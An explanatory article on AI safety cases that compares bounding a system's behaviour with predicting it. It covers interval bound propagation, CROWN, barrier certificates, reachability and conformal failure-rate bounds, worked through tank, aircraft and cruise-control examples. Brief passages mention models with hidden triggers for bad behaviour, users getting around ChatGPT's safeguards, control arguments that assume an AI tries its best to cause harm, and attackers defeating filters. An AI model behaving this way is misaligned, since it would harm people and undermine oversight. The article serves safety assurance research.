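# Bounding rather than predicting as a basis for AI safety cases

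## What a safety case must show, and how a bound differs from a prediction

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since about 2024, AI companies and governments have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

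A safety case must use what is known about a system now to support a claim about what it will do later. One way is to predict what the system will probably do and show that this is harmless. Another is to bound its behaviour by showing that it stays within some set, or that the system fails no more often than some rate, without determining what the system will do within those limits.

### The parts of a safety case

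*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results, expert reports or proofs, supports the arguments. In the paper's hypothetical example, the objective is a chance below 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) uses a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment period as its illustration.

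The objective of a safety case, which safety engineers also call the "top claim", is about an outcome. Buhl and colleagues do not accept "We tested the model with the best available methods" as a top claim, even if it is true, because it describes a process. They also put the burden of proof on the developer and treat the system as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

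Nobody can directly check a top claim such as "the system won't cause a catastrophe," so the writer of a safety case breaks it into sub-claims. Clymer and colleagues would first replace "catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's server. They would then examine how each part of the deployed system could cause one of those outcomes alone, and then how the parts could cause one together.

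The argument is the reasoning that connects the sub-claims to the claim above them, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The reader has to guess why the test results are enough to establish the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a strict standard for this reasoning. A step is deductive if its sub-claims, when true, guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive where possible, and they want the writer to acknowledge the gap where it isn't. Closing a gap usually takes an extra sub-claim, which they call a side claim, such as "these are the only three ways the test could go wrong". Side claims state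 assumptions, and they need evidence as other claims do. Writers should also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, such as evidence that is irrelevant or too weak for its claim, or evidence that the claim is false.

### A tank that must not overflow

Take a tank that loses a fifth of its contents every minute and receives some inflow w. If the level now is x, the level a minute later is

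x(next) = 0.8x + w

The tank starts empty and overflows when the level reaches 1. The top claim is that the level stays below 1 for as long as the tank is in use. Whether this is true depends on w, which can change from minute to minute.

Suppose past readings put the inflow at about 0.1. The level then goes 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, rising toward 0.5, where drainage and inflow balance (x = 0.8x + 0.1). This 0.5 is a point prediction, a single best guess with no guaranteed margin. It looks safe because half the tank would still be empty.

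Now suppose we know only that w lies between 0 and 0.15. We can't predict the exact level, but we know it will be between 0 and 0.15 after one minute, between 0 and 0.27 after two, and between 0 and 0.366 after three. A tank that starts at 0 can never rise above 0.75, because if the level is at most 0.75 now, then a minute later it is at most 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.15, which is 0.75 again. Control engineers call the range from 0 to 0.75 an invariant set, because a system that starts inside it stays inside it. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) lists finding invariant sets among the uses of reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can reach.

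The 0.75 is a bound, a limit that the true level provably does not pass if the stated assumptions hold. Here the assumptions are the empty start, the 0.8 and the limit on w.

If the best available limit on w is 0.25, the top of the range after k minutes is 1.25 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ), which rises towards 1.25. It is 0.988 after 7 minutes and 1.040 after 8. From then on the range includes overflow, so the top claim has no proof. The tank could still be safe, because the inflow may never stay near 0.25 for eight minutes in a row. The calculation proves the top claim only if the limit on w is 0.2 or lower.

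### Sound, tight, loose

A method is sound if its bounds always contain the true value when its assumptions hold. A bound is tight if it is close to the true value, loose if it is far from it, and vacuous if it is so wide that it rules nothing out. A sound method can easily produce a useless bound, such as "the level is between zero and infinity", which is never wrong but rules nothing out.

For most systems more complicated than a tank, nobody can compute the exact set of reachable states, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) points out that an analyst may then wrongly conclude that a safe system is unsafe, because the set includes bad states that the system never reaches. As long as the assumptions hold, the analyst cannot wrongly conclude that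 an unsafe system is safe.

According to *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), the slack between the computed set and the exact one is usually unknown, so an apparent violation may be spurious. Showing that a system is unsafe requires an inner approximation, which contains only states the system can reach. In the tank example, the arithmetic adds no slack. If the true limit on w is 0.15 but the operator can only establish 0.25, the whole gap between 0.75 and 1.25 comes from the operator's ignorance about the inflow.

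Tightening a bound also takes computation, and a tight bound is not much help if it takes too much computation to obtain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which uses an understanding of neural networks' internals to prove claims about them, judges proofs by both tightness and length.

### How each kind of argument fails

The prediction can go wrong without warning, even if it gets the average inflow right. Suppose the inflow averages 0.1 over the year, as predicted, but surges to 0.25 for five minutes. Starting from 0.5, the level rises to 0.65, 0.77, 0.866, 0.943 and then 1.004, and the tank overflows. An error bar helps, but one calculated from the same readings is least reliable when those readings are unrepresentative.

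A bound can be too loose to use, as with the limit of 0.25. The operator can see this problem, because a bound of 1.25 provides no proof that the level will stay below 1, and can fit a narrower pipe. A false assumption is worse because it can go unnoticed. If the safety case assumes a limit of 0.15 but the inflow runs at 0.22, the level passes 1 at step 11, even though the proof of the 0.75 bound is valid. A bound gives no more warning of a false assumption than a prediction does.

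A bound leaves something more definite to check than a prediction does. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the step from "w never exceeds 0.15" to "the tank never overflows" is deductive, given the equation and the empty start, so the remaining doubt is about the premises. The step from "w is usually about 0.1" to the same conclusion is inductive, however good the readings are.

Evidence for the limit can still be weak. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. Suppose the operator has a clean log of 1,000 readings, meaning all are below 0.15. If the limit is real, the log is certain to be clean. If the inflow exceeds 0.15 once in every 10,000 readings on average, independently each time, the log will still be clean about 90% of the time. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, divides the difference between those two probabilities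 by their sum. The log scores about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means the evidence is worthless and 1 means it is conclusive. An inspection that finds a pipe too narrow to pass more than 0.15 a minute would score close to 1.

The 0.8 needs the same scrutiny, since no real tank drains by exactly a fifth. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) accept such simplifications in a safety case if the writer demonstrates that they are true enough for the decision at hand. With inflow up to 0.15, the 0.8 is true enough if the real tank keeps no more than 85% of its contents each minute, because the proof still holds. If the tank keeps 90%, the ceiling rises to 1.5 and the proof fails.

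### Outputs, failure rates and effects

Suppose an AI system now sets the inflow. We could put a limit on any of three different things, and a safety case can be badly wrong if its evidence establishes a limit on one but its conclusion is about another.

A bound can limit the model's outputs (the AI never commands an inflow above 0.15), its failure rate (the tank overflows in at most one run in 1,000), or its effects in the world (the level never passes 0.75). Deriving a limit on effects from a limit on outputs requires the equation for the tank, and the derivation fails if the equation is wrong. The operator can bound the failure rate without the equation by counting overflows in test runs, but this bound allows some overflows and holds only for runs that resemble the tests.

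With language models, the gap between outputs and effects is much wider. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) describe several tools for bounding how often a model's text breaks a rule, for instance by leaking personal data, when the prompts come from a specified distribution. They distinguish these tools from their own work, which concerns the software between the model and the outside world and the actions it lets through, such as network requests, payments and file deletions. They also rank guarantees by what they cover. Empirical guarantees cover the inputs someone tested, distributional ones cover an assumed distribution of inputs, and universal ones cover every action the model could issue. Their own guarantee is universal, but only for effects that pass through that software, and it doesn't cover whether the model's text is truthful.

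Harm to a person usually happens outside the AI system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ruling out such harm requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings.

Failure rates have a longer history in engineering. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) model their approach on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of operating inputs for an AI system, and that a statistical test check whether the system complies. The test doesn't require access to the system's internals, but it assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. It also covers random disturbances, not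 deliberate attacks, so the resulting failure rate holds only under these conditions.

### When nobody has the equation

The tank is easy because someone has written down how it works, which no one has done for a frontier model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways AI systems differ from aircraft. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of designing them in. The model's behaviour can change with the prompt or with further training, and an outside supplier may update the model without telling the company that built a product on it.

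A prediction about an AI system relies heavily on how the system has behaved so far. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. In a more extreme case, they add, a model could have a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find by testing.

Bounding doesn't get around this by itself, because somebody still has to supply the 0.15. If that number comes from a belief about how the AI tends to behave, the bound is only as reliable as the belief. A bound based on the width of the pipe holds whatever the AI commands. The choice between bounding and predicting matters mainly because a limit can sometimes come from a part of the system that engineers do understand. However, a limit wide enough to cover every possible behaviour may be too wide to prove anything, like the 0.25.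 The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) states that, with current models and methods, quantitative bounds cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

The same distinction applies to the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI. In a control argument, the developer assumes that the AI may try its best to cause harm and argues that the restrictions around it would prevent that harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the AI could cause harm but predicts that it won't.

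The main positions are these:

- Control engineers, in the approach that *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) reviews, compute a set that contains every reachable state and check that it misses the unsafe region.
- Levy and Perl would treat the AI as a black box and cap its failure rate from samples.
- Moon and Varshney assume nothing about the model and prove that the software around it lets through only permitted actions.
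- Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, relative to a world model.
- Where no single world model deserves trust, their definition also allows a whole set of models, which opens the way to guarding against the worst case among them.
- *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) rests safety on prediction, with a predictor that grows more accurate as it gets more computing power and a guardrail that relies on its honest answers.
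- *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives up the demand for certainty, on the grounds that short heuristic arguments about a large network can exist where short proofs do not.

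## Computing an enclosure of everything a system can do

The ceiling of 0.75 on the tank holds for every sequence of inflows between 0 and 0.15, for as long as the tank is in use. There are infinitely many such sequences, so no test programme could run them all, but one line of arithmetic covers them all. An over-approximation is also called an enclosure, and the best argument for computing one is that it includes the cases nobody thought to test.

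An attack can miss an error that exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. They changed each pixel in a picture of an eight by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most worsened the network's answer. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still read the worst picture they had found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network read it as a two.

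ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced its large rule table with 45 small neural networks that determine when the aircraft turns. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every possible near-collision and computed backwards, one second at a time, which earlier situations could have led to it. They usually found, within a minute, a path leading back to the moment the two aircraft come into range, ten nautical miles apart. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

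Random simulation rarely produces these cases. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft started out vertically separated. About seven ended in near-collisions, all with the protected aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower. The backward computation found a near-collision with the protected aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

### Arithmetic with ranges

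The simplest way to compute an enclosure is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and each operation with a rule that returns every result the operation could give:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- an increasing function f turns [a, b] into [f(a), f(b)]

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) explains how these rules chain together. The output range of one step becomes the input range of the next, and the last range contains every value the whole calculation can produce.

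A neural network is a long chain of simple steps, so the same thing works there, under the name of interval bound propagation. Each layer of a basic network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. It then usually applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. To prove that no small change to a picture can alter the network's answer, the calculation runs as follows:

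1. Give each pixel a range, from ε below its actual value to ε above it.
2. Push the ranges through the weights. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre and its radius. The new centre is whatever the layer computes from the old centres. The new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by its weight with any minus sign dropped. Take a neuron that computes 2x − 3y + 1, with x = 1 ± 0.1 and y = 0.5 ± 0.1. Its centre is 1.5 and its radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its value lies in [1, 2].
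3. Apply ReLU to both ends of each range. [1, 2] stays as it is, and [−1, 2] would become [0, 2].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer, which gives a range of scores for each possible answer.
5. Compare the scores. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, no change of size ε can make the network wrong.

All of this takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the result can be inconclusive. Suppose safety requires some quantity to be at least zero. As Boetius and colleagues explain, a lower limit of zero or more proves safety, and an upper limit below zero disproves it. If the range straddles zero, the limits don't establish whether the system is safe.

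### Where the slack comes from

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a true range of [0, 1] for x between 0 and 2. Up to x = 1, the second term is 0, so f(x) = x. After that, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the first term and [0, 1] for the second, and subtracting the second range from the first gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2]. This range is sound but three times as wide as it needs to be. The difference could be −1 only if the first term were 0, which requires x = 0, and the second were 1, which requires x = 2. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it keeps only the range of each term, not the fact that both depend on the same x.

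*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) traces the loss of precision to the step where a network copies a value so that two neurons can use it. The pairs (x, x) form only the diagonal of a square, but interval arithmetic keeps the whole square. Copying happens throughout a neural network because the neurons in a layer usually receive the same inputs. Mirman and colleagues also prove that any ReLU network that classifies as few as three points has some true property that interval arithmetic cannot prove.

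Overestimation is worse in a loop, because each step starts with the slack from the step before. Moore's classic example is a square that rotates without changing size. After the square turns 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 (about 1.41) times as wide. If the computation keeps only the box and turns that by 45 degrees, the next box is wider by the same factor. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, calculate that a width of 0.1 grows to 1.6 after eight turns, when the true square is back where it started. After ten turns the box is 32 times as wide as the square. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

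The box can grow even when the system itself settles down. Suppose the square also shrinks by a fifth at every turn. After ten turns the true square has about a tenth of its original width, while the box has grown to 3.4 times that width. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains why this happens in general. If a matrix A updates the state, A determines whether the true set shrinks, but |A|, the same matrix with all its minus signs removed, determines whether the boxes shrink. The tank has only one variable, so its bound did not have this problem.

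One fix for the rotating square is to let the box turn with it. Zhang and Yap tried this with a technique named after Lohner, which tracks the set's orientation between steps. The number of small boxes needed to cover the square to a fixed accuracy stayed at 85 throughout the revolution, whereas it kept growing without the technique.

### Carrying lines instead of numbers

A more general way to preserve correlations is to record how each value depends on the input. CROWN and DeepPoly do this with a linear relaxation, which bounds each function between two straight lines (or planes, when there are several inputs), one never above the function and one never below it.

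*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for bounding a network's operations with linear functions. Weighted sums are already linear and need no approximation. ReLU bends at zero, so it needs separate upper and lower bounds when its input can be either negative or positive. If the input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) is an upper bound, and any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound.

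Now try the function f again. Since x is never negative here, ReLU(x) is simply x. The other ReLU has an input between −1 and 1, so its upper line is x/2, and with α = 1 its lower line is x − 1. Therefore

x − x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1)

The left side is x/2, which is at least 0, and the right side is 1. The enclosure is therefore [0, 1], which is exact. The x's on the right cancel because we haven't yet replaced either one with a range.

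With α = 0 instead of α = 1, the upper limit would be 2, which is sound but no tighter than before. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for slopes that give tighter bounds. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can make the result looser but not unsound.

CROWN works from the output back to the input, substituting one layer's linear bounds into the next. Li and colleagues estimate that a pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, which developers compute repeatedly when training a network. The resulting bounds are seldom exact on a real network, because each nonlinear function loosens them somewhat, but they are usually much tighter than those from plain interval arithmetic.

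### Splitting into cases

A bound that is too loose over the whole range of inputs may be tight enough over each half. Branch and bound applies this idea systematically. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, normally begins by searching for a counterexample, since finding one would make the remaining steps unnecessary. It then computes a single bound for all the inputs together. If that bound doesn't prove them safe, it cuts the input box in two, bounds each half, discards the pieces it can prove safe and cuts the rest again. It stops when no pieces are left, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out.

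With plain intervals, the computed range of f on any piece of [1, 2] with width w is [1 − w, 1 + w]. Halving the width halves the slack, so getting within 0.01 of the true range takes 100 pieces. That is easy to compute for one input, but if six inputs all needed cutting this finely, there would be a trillion pieces.

Better bounds reduce the number of cuts. With linear relaxations, one cut at x = 1 puts each ReLU entirely on one side of its bend, after which the linear bounds are exact. Cutting along the input that affects the bound most also helps. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

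A verifier is complete if it always finishes with either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic by itself is incomplete, but Boetius and colleagues note that repeatedly halving the input intervals makes it complete. Even a complete verifier may take too long to be practical, because completeness only guarantees an answer in finite time.

Boetius and colleagues also use the pieces to bound a probability. Given a distribution of inputs, the pieces proved unsafe set a lower limit on the chance of an unsafe output, and the pieces proved safe set an upper limit. If the assumed distribution is correct, both limits hold with certainty, whereas a limit from random samples holds only with some level of confidence. On one set of ACAS Xu problems, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program.

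### Training a network to be easy to verify

Ordinary training does not take verification into account. Mirman and colleagues report that verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which a normally trained network withstands attack. Gowal and colleagues address this by making the enclosure part of training.

Gowal and colleagues add a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers. They calculate it from the worst scores that the intervals allow, which are the lowest for the right answer and the highest for every other answer. Applying this penalty at full strength from the start makes training unstable, so they begin with both ε and the penalty's weight at zero and raise them gradually. For the trained network, even plain intervals are fairly tight.

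They report the share of test images that the network gets wrong or for which they have no proof of robustness. On handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, they cut this share from the previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%. On small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, they cut it from 78.22% to 67.96%. The digit result is a success, but about two thirds of the photographs still had no guarantee, even though the developers had built the network to be verified.

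### When the network controls something

The analysis so far covers a single output of the network. A controller produces outputs repeatedly, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Bak and Tran point out that much of the earlier work on ACAS Xu concerned single outputs, for instance that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the system commands a few seconds later.

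The direct approach is set propagation. In a simple version, the next state is

next state = state + (natural motion + effect of the control + disturbance) × time step

The analyst starts with a box of possible starting states and encloses every command the controller could give for any state in the box. A second enclosure must contain every state that could follow under any of those commands and any allowed disturbance. The analyst checks this second enclosure against the unsafe region, then uses it as the starting box for the next step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates in this way between CROWN for the controller and Taylor models (polynomials with an error range attached) for the physics.

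Lost correlation and wrapping are problems here too. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two methods. The first takes less computation but keeps only a box after each step, so it loses the connections between variables and between moments in time. The second, more careful method uses linear relaxations to write each later state in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. The paper's program uses boxes by default and switches to the second method at the steps where a box is too loose to pass the check.

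Set propagation requires an equation for the dynamics, a range for the starting state and a range for the disturbance at each step. It requires no probabilities, so the analyst needn't know which disturbances are common.

The computation can also run backwards from the unsafe states, as it did for Bak and Tran. Pushing a set backwards through a neural network is hard, so they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and ran the networks on every grid point involved. When they restricted the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof assumes perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward computation.

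### Proofs without a time limit

Set propagation covers a fixed number of steps. Its errors compound from one step to the next, as *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, explains, and this puts guarantees for unlimited time out of its reach. A barrier certificate can provide one. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every allowed starting state.
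- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- No single step leads from a state where B is zero or negative to one where B is positive.

A system that meets these conditions can never become unsafe, because it would have to cross from one side to the other at some step, which the third condition rules out. For the tank, B(x) = x − 0.75 works, and checking this doesn't require calculating the level at minute 50. B is −0.75 when the tank is empty and 0.25 when it overflows, and the third condition holds because the range from 0 to 0.75 is an invariant set.

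Finding B is the hard part. Each condition on a candidate B is an inequality over a region of states, and Li and colleagues check such inequalities with the same bounding program they use for networks. The candidate can itself be a trained neural network, but then the check is essential, because training enforces the conditions only at the states it samples. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested a learned barrier of this kind without a proof, and the barrier often failed to keep the system safe.

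Like set propagation, a barrier certificate needs an equation for the dynamics. It also requires a stronger assumption about disturbances, because the limit on them has to hold for as long as the system runs. If the inflow to the tank exceeds 0.15 even once, even in year ten, the certificate no longer proves anything.

### States from which no action helps

So far the controller has been fixed, and the question was whether it is safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability identifies the states from which some sequence of actions could still avoid failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the central equation, which in slightly different notation is

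V(z) = min( l(z), max over actions of V(next z) )

Here z is the state and l(z) is the safety margin in that state. The margin is negative if the system has failed. The value V(z) is the smallest margin the system will have if it takes the best possible actions from now on. It equals the lower of the current margin and the smallest margin on the best path from the next state. If V(z) is negative, failure is certain whatever the system does.

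Suppose a cart is d units from a wall and moves v units towards it per step, and braking takes 1 off the speed for the next step. The margin is d, so the cart fails if d goes below zero. At distance 5 and speed 3, full braking takes the distance to 2, then 0, then −1, and coasting is worse. The value is therefore min(5, −1) = −1, so the cart cannot avoid a crash even though it is still 5 units from the wall. At distance 6 and the same speed, full braking takes the distance to 3, then 1, then 0, and the cart stops just touching the wall. The value there is 0, which means the cart can only just avoid a crash.

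This makes the value function useful for a safety filter, a component that overrides unsafe actions. Another controller drives the cart while the value is well above zero. When the value reaches zero, the filter takes over and brakes. At speed 3, the filter would allow one more step of coasting from distance 9 but not from distance 6.

The equation above leaves out disturbances. To include them, the analyst assumes that the worst allowed disturbance follows each action. If a slippery floor can carry the moving cart one unit further on each step, the cart needs 9 units to stop from speed 3 instead of 6. The method therefore requires both a model of what every action does in every state and a limit on the disturbances.

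It also takes a great deal of computation. The traditional way calculates V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has a million points for a system with three variables and 10²⁴ for one with twelve. Nakamura and colleagues write that this has in practice limited the method to simple descriptions of the state and to collision constraints that engineers specify by hand. Their own version runs the recursion inside a learned model of the world, so any assurance applies only to the world as the model represents it.

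### A cruise controller verified for five seconds

Cruise control is a standard test problem for programs that verify neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car following another. The state consists of six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car.

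The leading car starts between 79 and 100 metres ahead, travelling at about 32 metres per second, and suddenly brakes. The car behind is travelling at about 30 metres per second. For the next five seconds, it has to keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres at the start.

Akinwande and colleagues proved that it does. They divided the five seconds into 50 equal steps, and their program took half a second of computing time. The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in the stated ranges, including those that test drivers would not try.

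Its assumptions are narrow, though. The set of disturbances contains only zero, so there is no wind, slope or sensor error. The leading car's braking command is fixed at 2 metres per second squared, and an emergency stop on a dry road is several times harder. The 50 steps only approximate continuous motion, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation error or what happens between steps. To allow for harder braking, an engineer could replace the fixed command with a range and run the program again. A wider range would give a wider enclosure, and at some point the proof would fail, either because the enclosure had become too loose or because the car really would come too close.

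## Bounding failure rates from samples

The cruise-control proof needed the weights of a network with 100 neurons and an equation for the motion of two cars. A frontier model is much larger, and nobody has an equation for the people who use it. A statistical bound requires neither the model's weights nor an equation for its surroundings. The tester runs the system on a sample of cases, counts the failures and works out how high the true failure rate could be.

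The arithmetic is the same for a thermostat and for a model with a trillion weights, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The tester also doesn't need a theory of why the system fails. If an unsuspected defect causes one wrong answer in 100, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen cases will almost certainly trigger it. An outside body can run such a test through the interface that customers use. As with counting overflows in test runs of the tank, the bound permits some failures and holds only for cases like those in the sample.

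### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's guesses into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model sorts incoming messages into "harmless", "unclear" and "dangerous" and gives each label a probability. The developer wants sets that omit the right label at most 10% of the time. The usual version is split conformal prediction, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, outline and then adapt to free text. With 99 examples it works like this:

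1. Set aside 99 messages that the model did not train on and that people have labelled correctly. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n cases and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9.
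4. For a new message, work out the score that each label would have if it were the right one. Keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.7, the set keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A message with probabilities of 0.55 for "harmless", 0.35 for "unclear" and 0.10 for "dangerous" gets the set {harmless, unclear}.

The set for the new message contains the right label with a probability of at least 90% if the 99 calibration cases and the new message are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The guarantee can fail for messages from attackers who have studied the filter, because those messages are not exchangeable with older ones.

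To prove this, suppose that no two of the 100 scores are equal, counting the new message's score for its right label. Every order is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is below the 90th calibration score exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are below it, which means its rank is 90 or less. The set contains the right label in these cases and omits it in all others. The probability of success is therefore exactly 90 in 100, and ties can only raise it.

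This proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. The guarantee is the same for a bad model as for a good one, but the bad model's sets contain more labels. In the extreme, they contain all three and rule nothing out.

### Where the errors fall

This kind of guarantee is called marginal coverage, because the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are dangerous, and the sets contain the right label for the other 900 but omit "dangerous" for all 100 dangerous ones. Coverage is 90%, yet the filter has missed every dangerous message. The proof doesn't rule this out, and it becomes more likely if the model does worst on rare cases.

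The developer can calibrate on dangerous messages alone, so that the guarantee holds within that group. For an error rate of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 of these messages, which is nine for 10% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the threshold's position is past the end of the list of calibration scores, and the method can keep its guarantee only by returning every possible label.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. With 99 independent cases, about 6% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 85%.

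### Conformal risk control

A set either contains the right label or doesn't, but many harms come in degrees. Conformal risk control covers any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a filter removes personal details from a model's answers, and the loss is the share of details that it misses. The rule is to pick the least strict setting at which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

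With 99 cases and an α of 10%, the total loss can be at most 9. The expected loss on the next answer is then at most 10%. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the rule allows nine misses, the same threshold as before.

To see why it works, suppose the developer also knew the new case's loss at each setting, and picked the least strict setting at which the average of all 100 losses was at most 10%. The new case's expected loss would then be at most 10%, because any of the 100 cases was equally likely to be the new one. Under the real rule, the developer assumes the new case has the worst possible loss, 1, and so never picks a less strict setting than that one. A stricter setting cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 10%.

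The developer can also choose a loss that counts only missed dangerous messages. But if one message in 1,000 is dangerous, a filter that misses all of them has a risk of only 0.1%. The target therefore has to be well below 0.1%, and a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration cases.

With free text, the model may also fail to generate any correct answer. Li, Hu and colleagues have the model generate a fixed number of candidate answers and keep the most reliable ones. No threshold can help if every candidate is wrong, so they estimate how often this happens and offer no guarantee of a lower failure rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a similar limit for systems that may decline to answer, which must abstain on a minimum share of questions.

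### Three thousand clean trials

Often the tester has no threshold to set and wants to know how high the failure rate could be. The standard method is to calculate the Clopper-Pearson limit. If a system fails x times in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. At any higher rate, so few failures would be even less likely.

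If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. One failure in those trials would raise it to 0.16%. The 95% means that at most 5% of the limits that testers calculate this way are below the true rate.

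| 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Average failures still permitted in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A product whose failure rate is bounded at one in a million could still fail 1,000 times in a billion uses. To reduce that number to one, the tester needs three times as many trials as the product will ever have uses. Extrapolating from more common failures takes fewer trials but gives an estimate instead of a bound.

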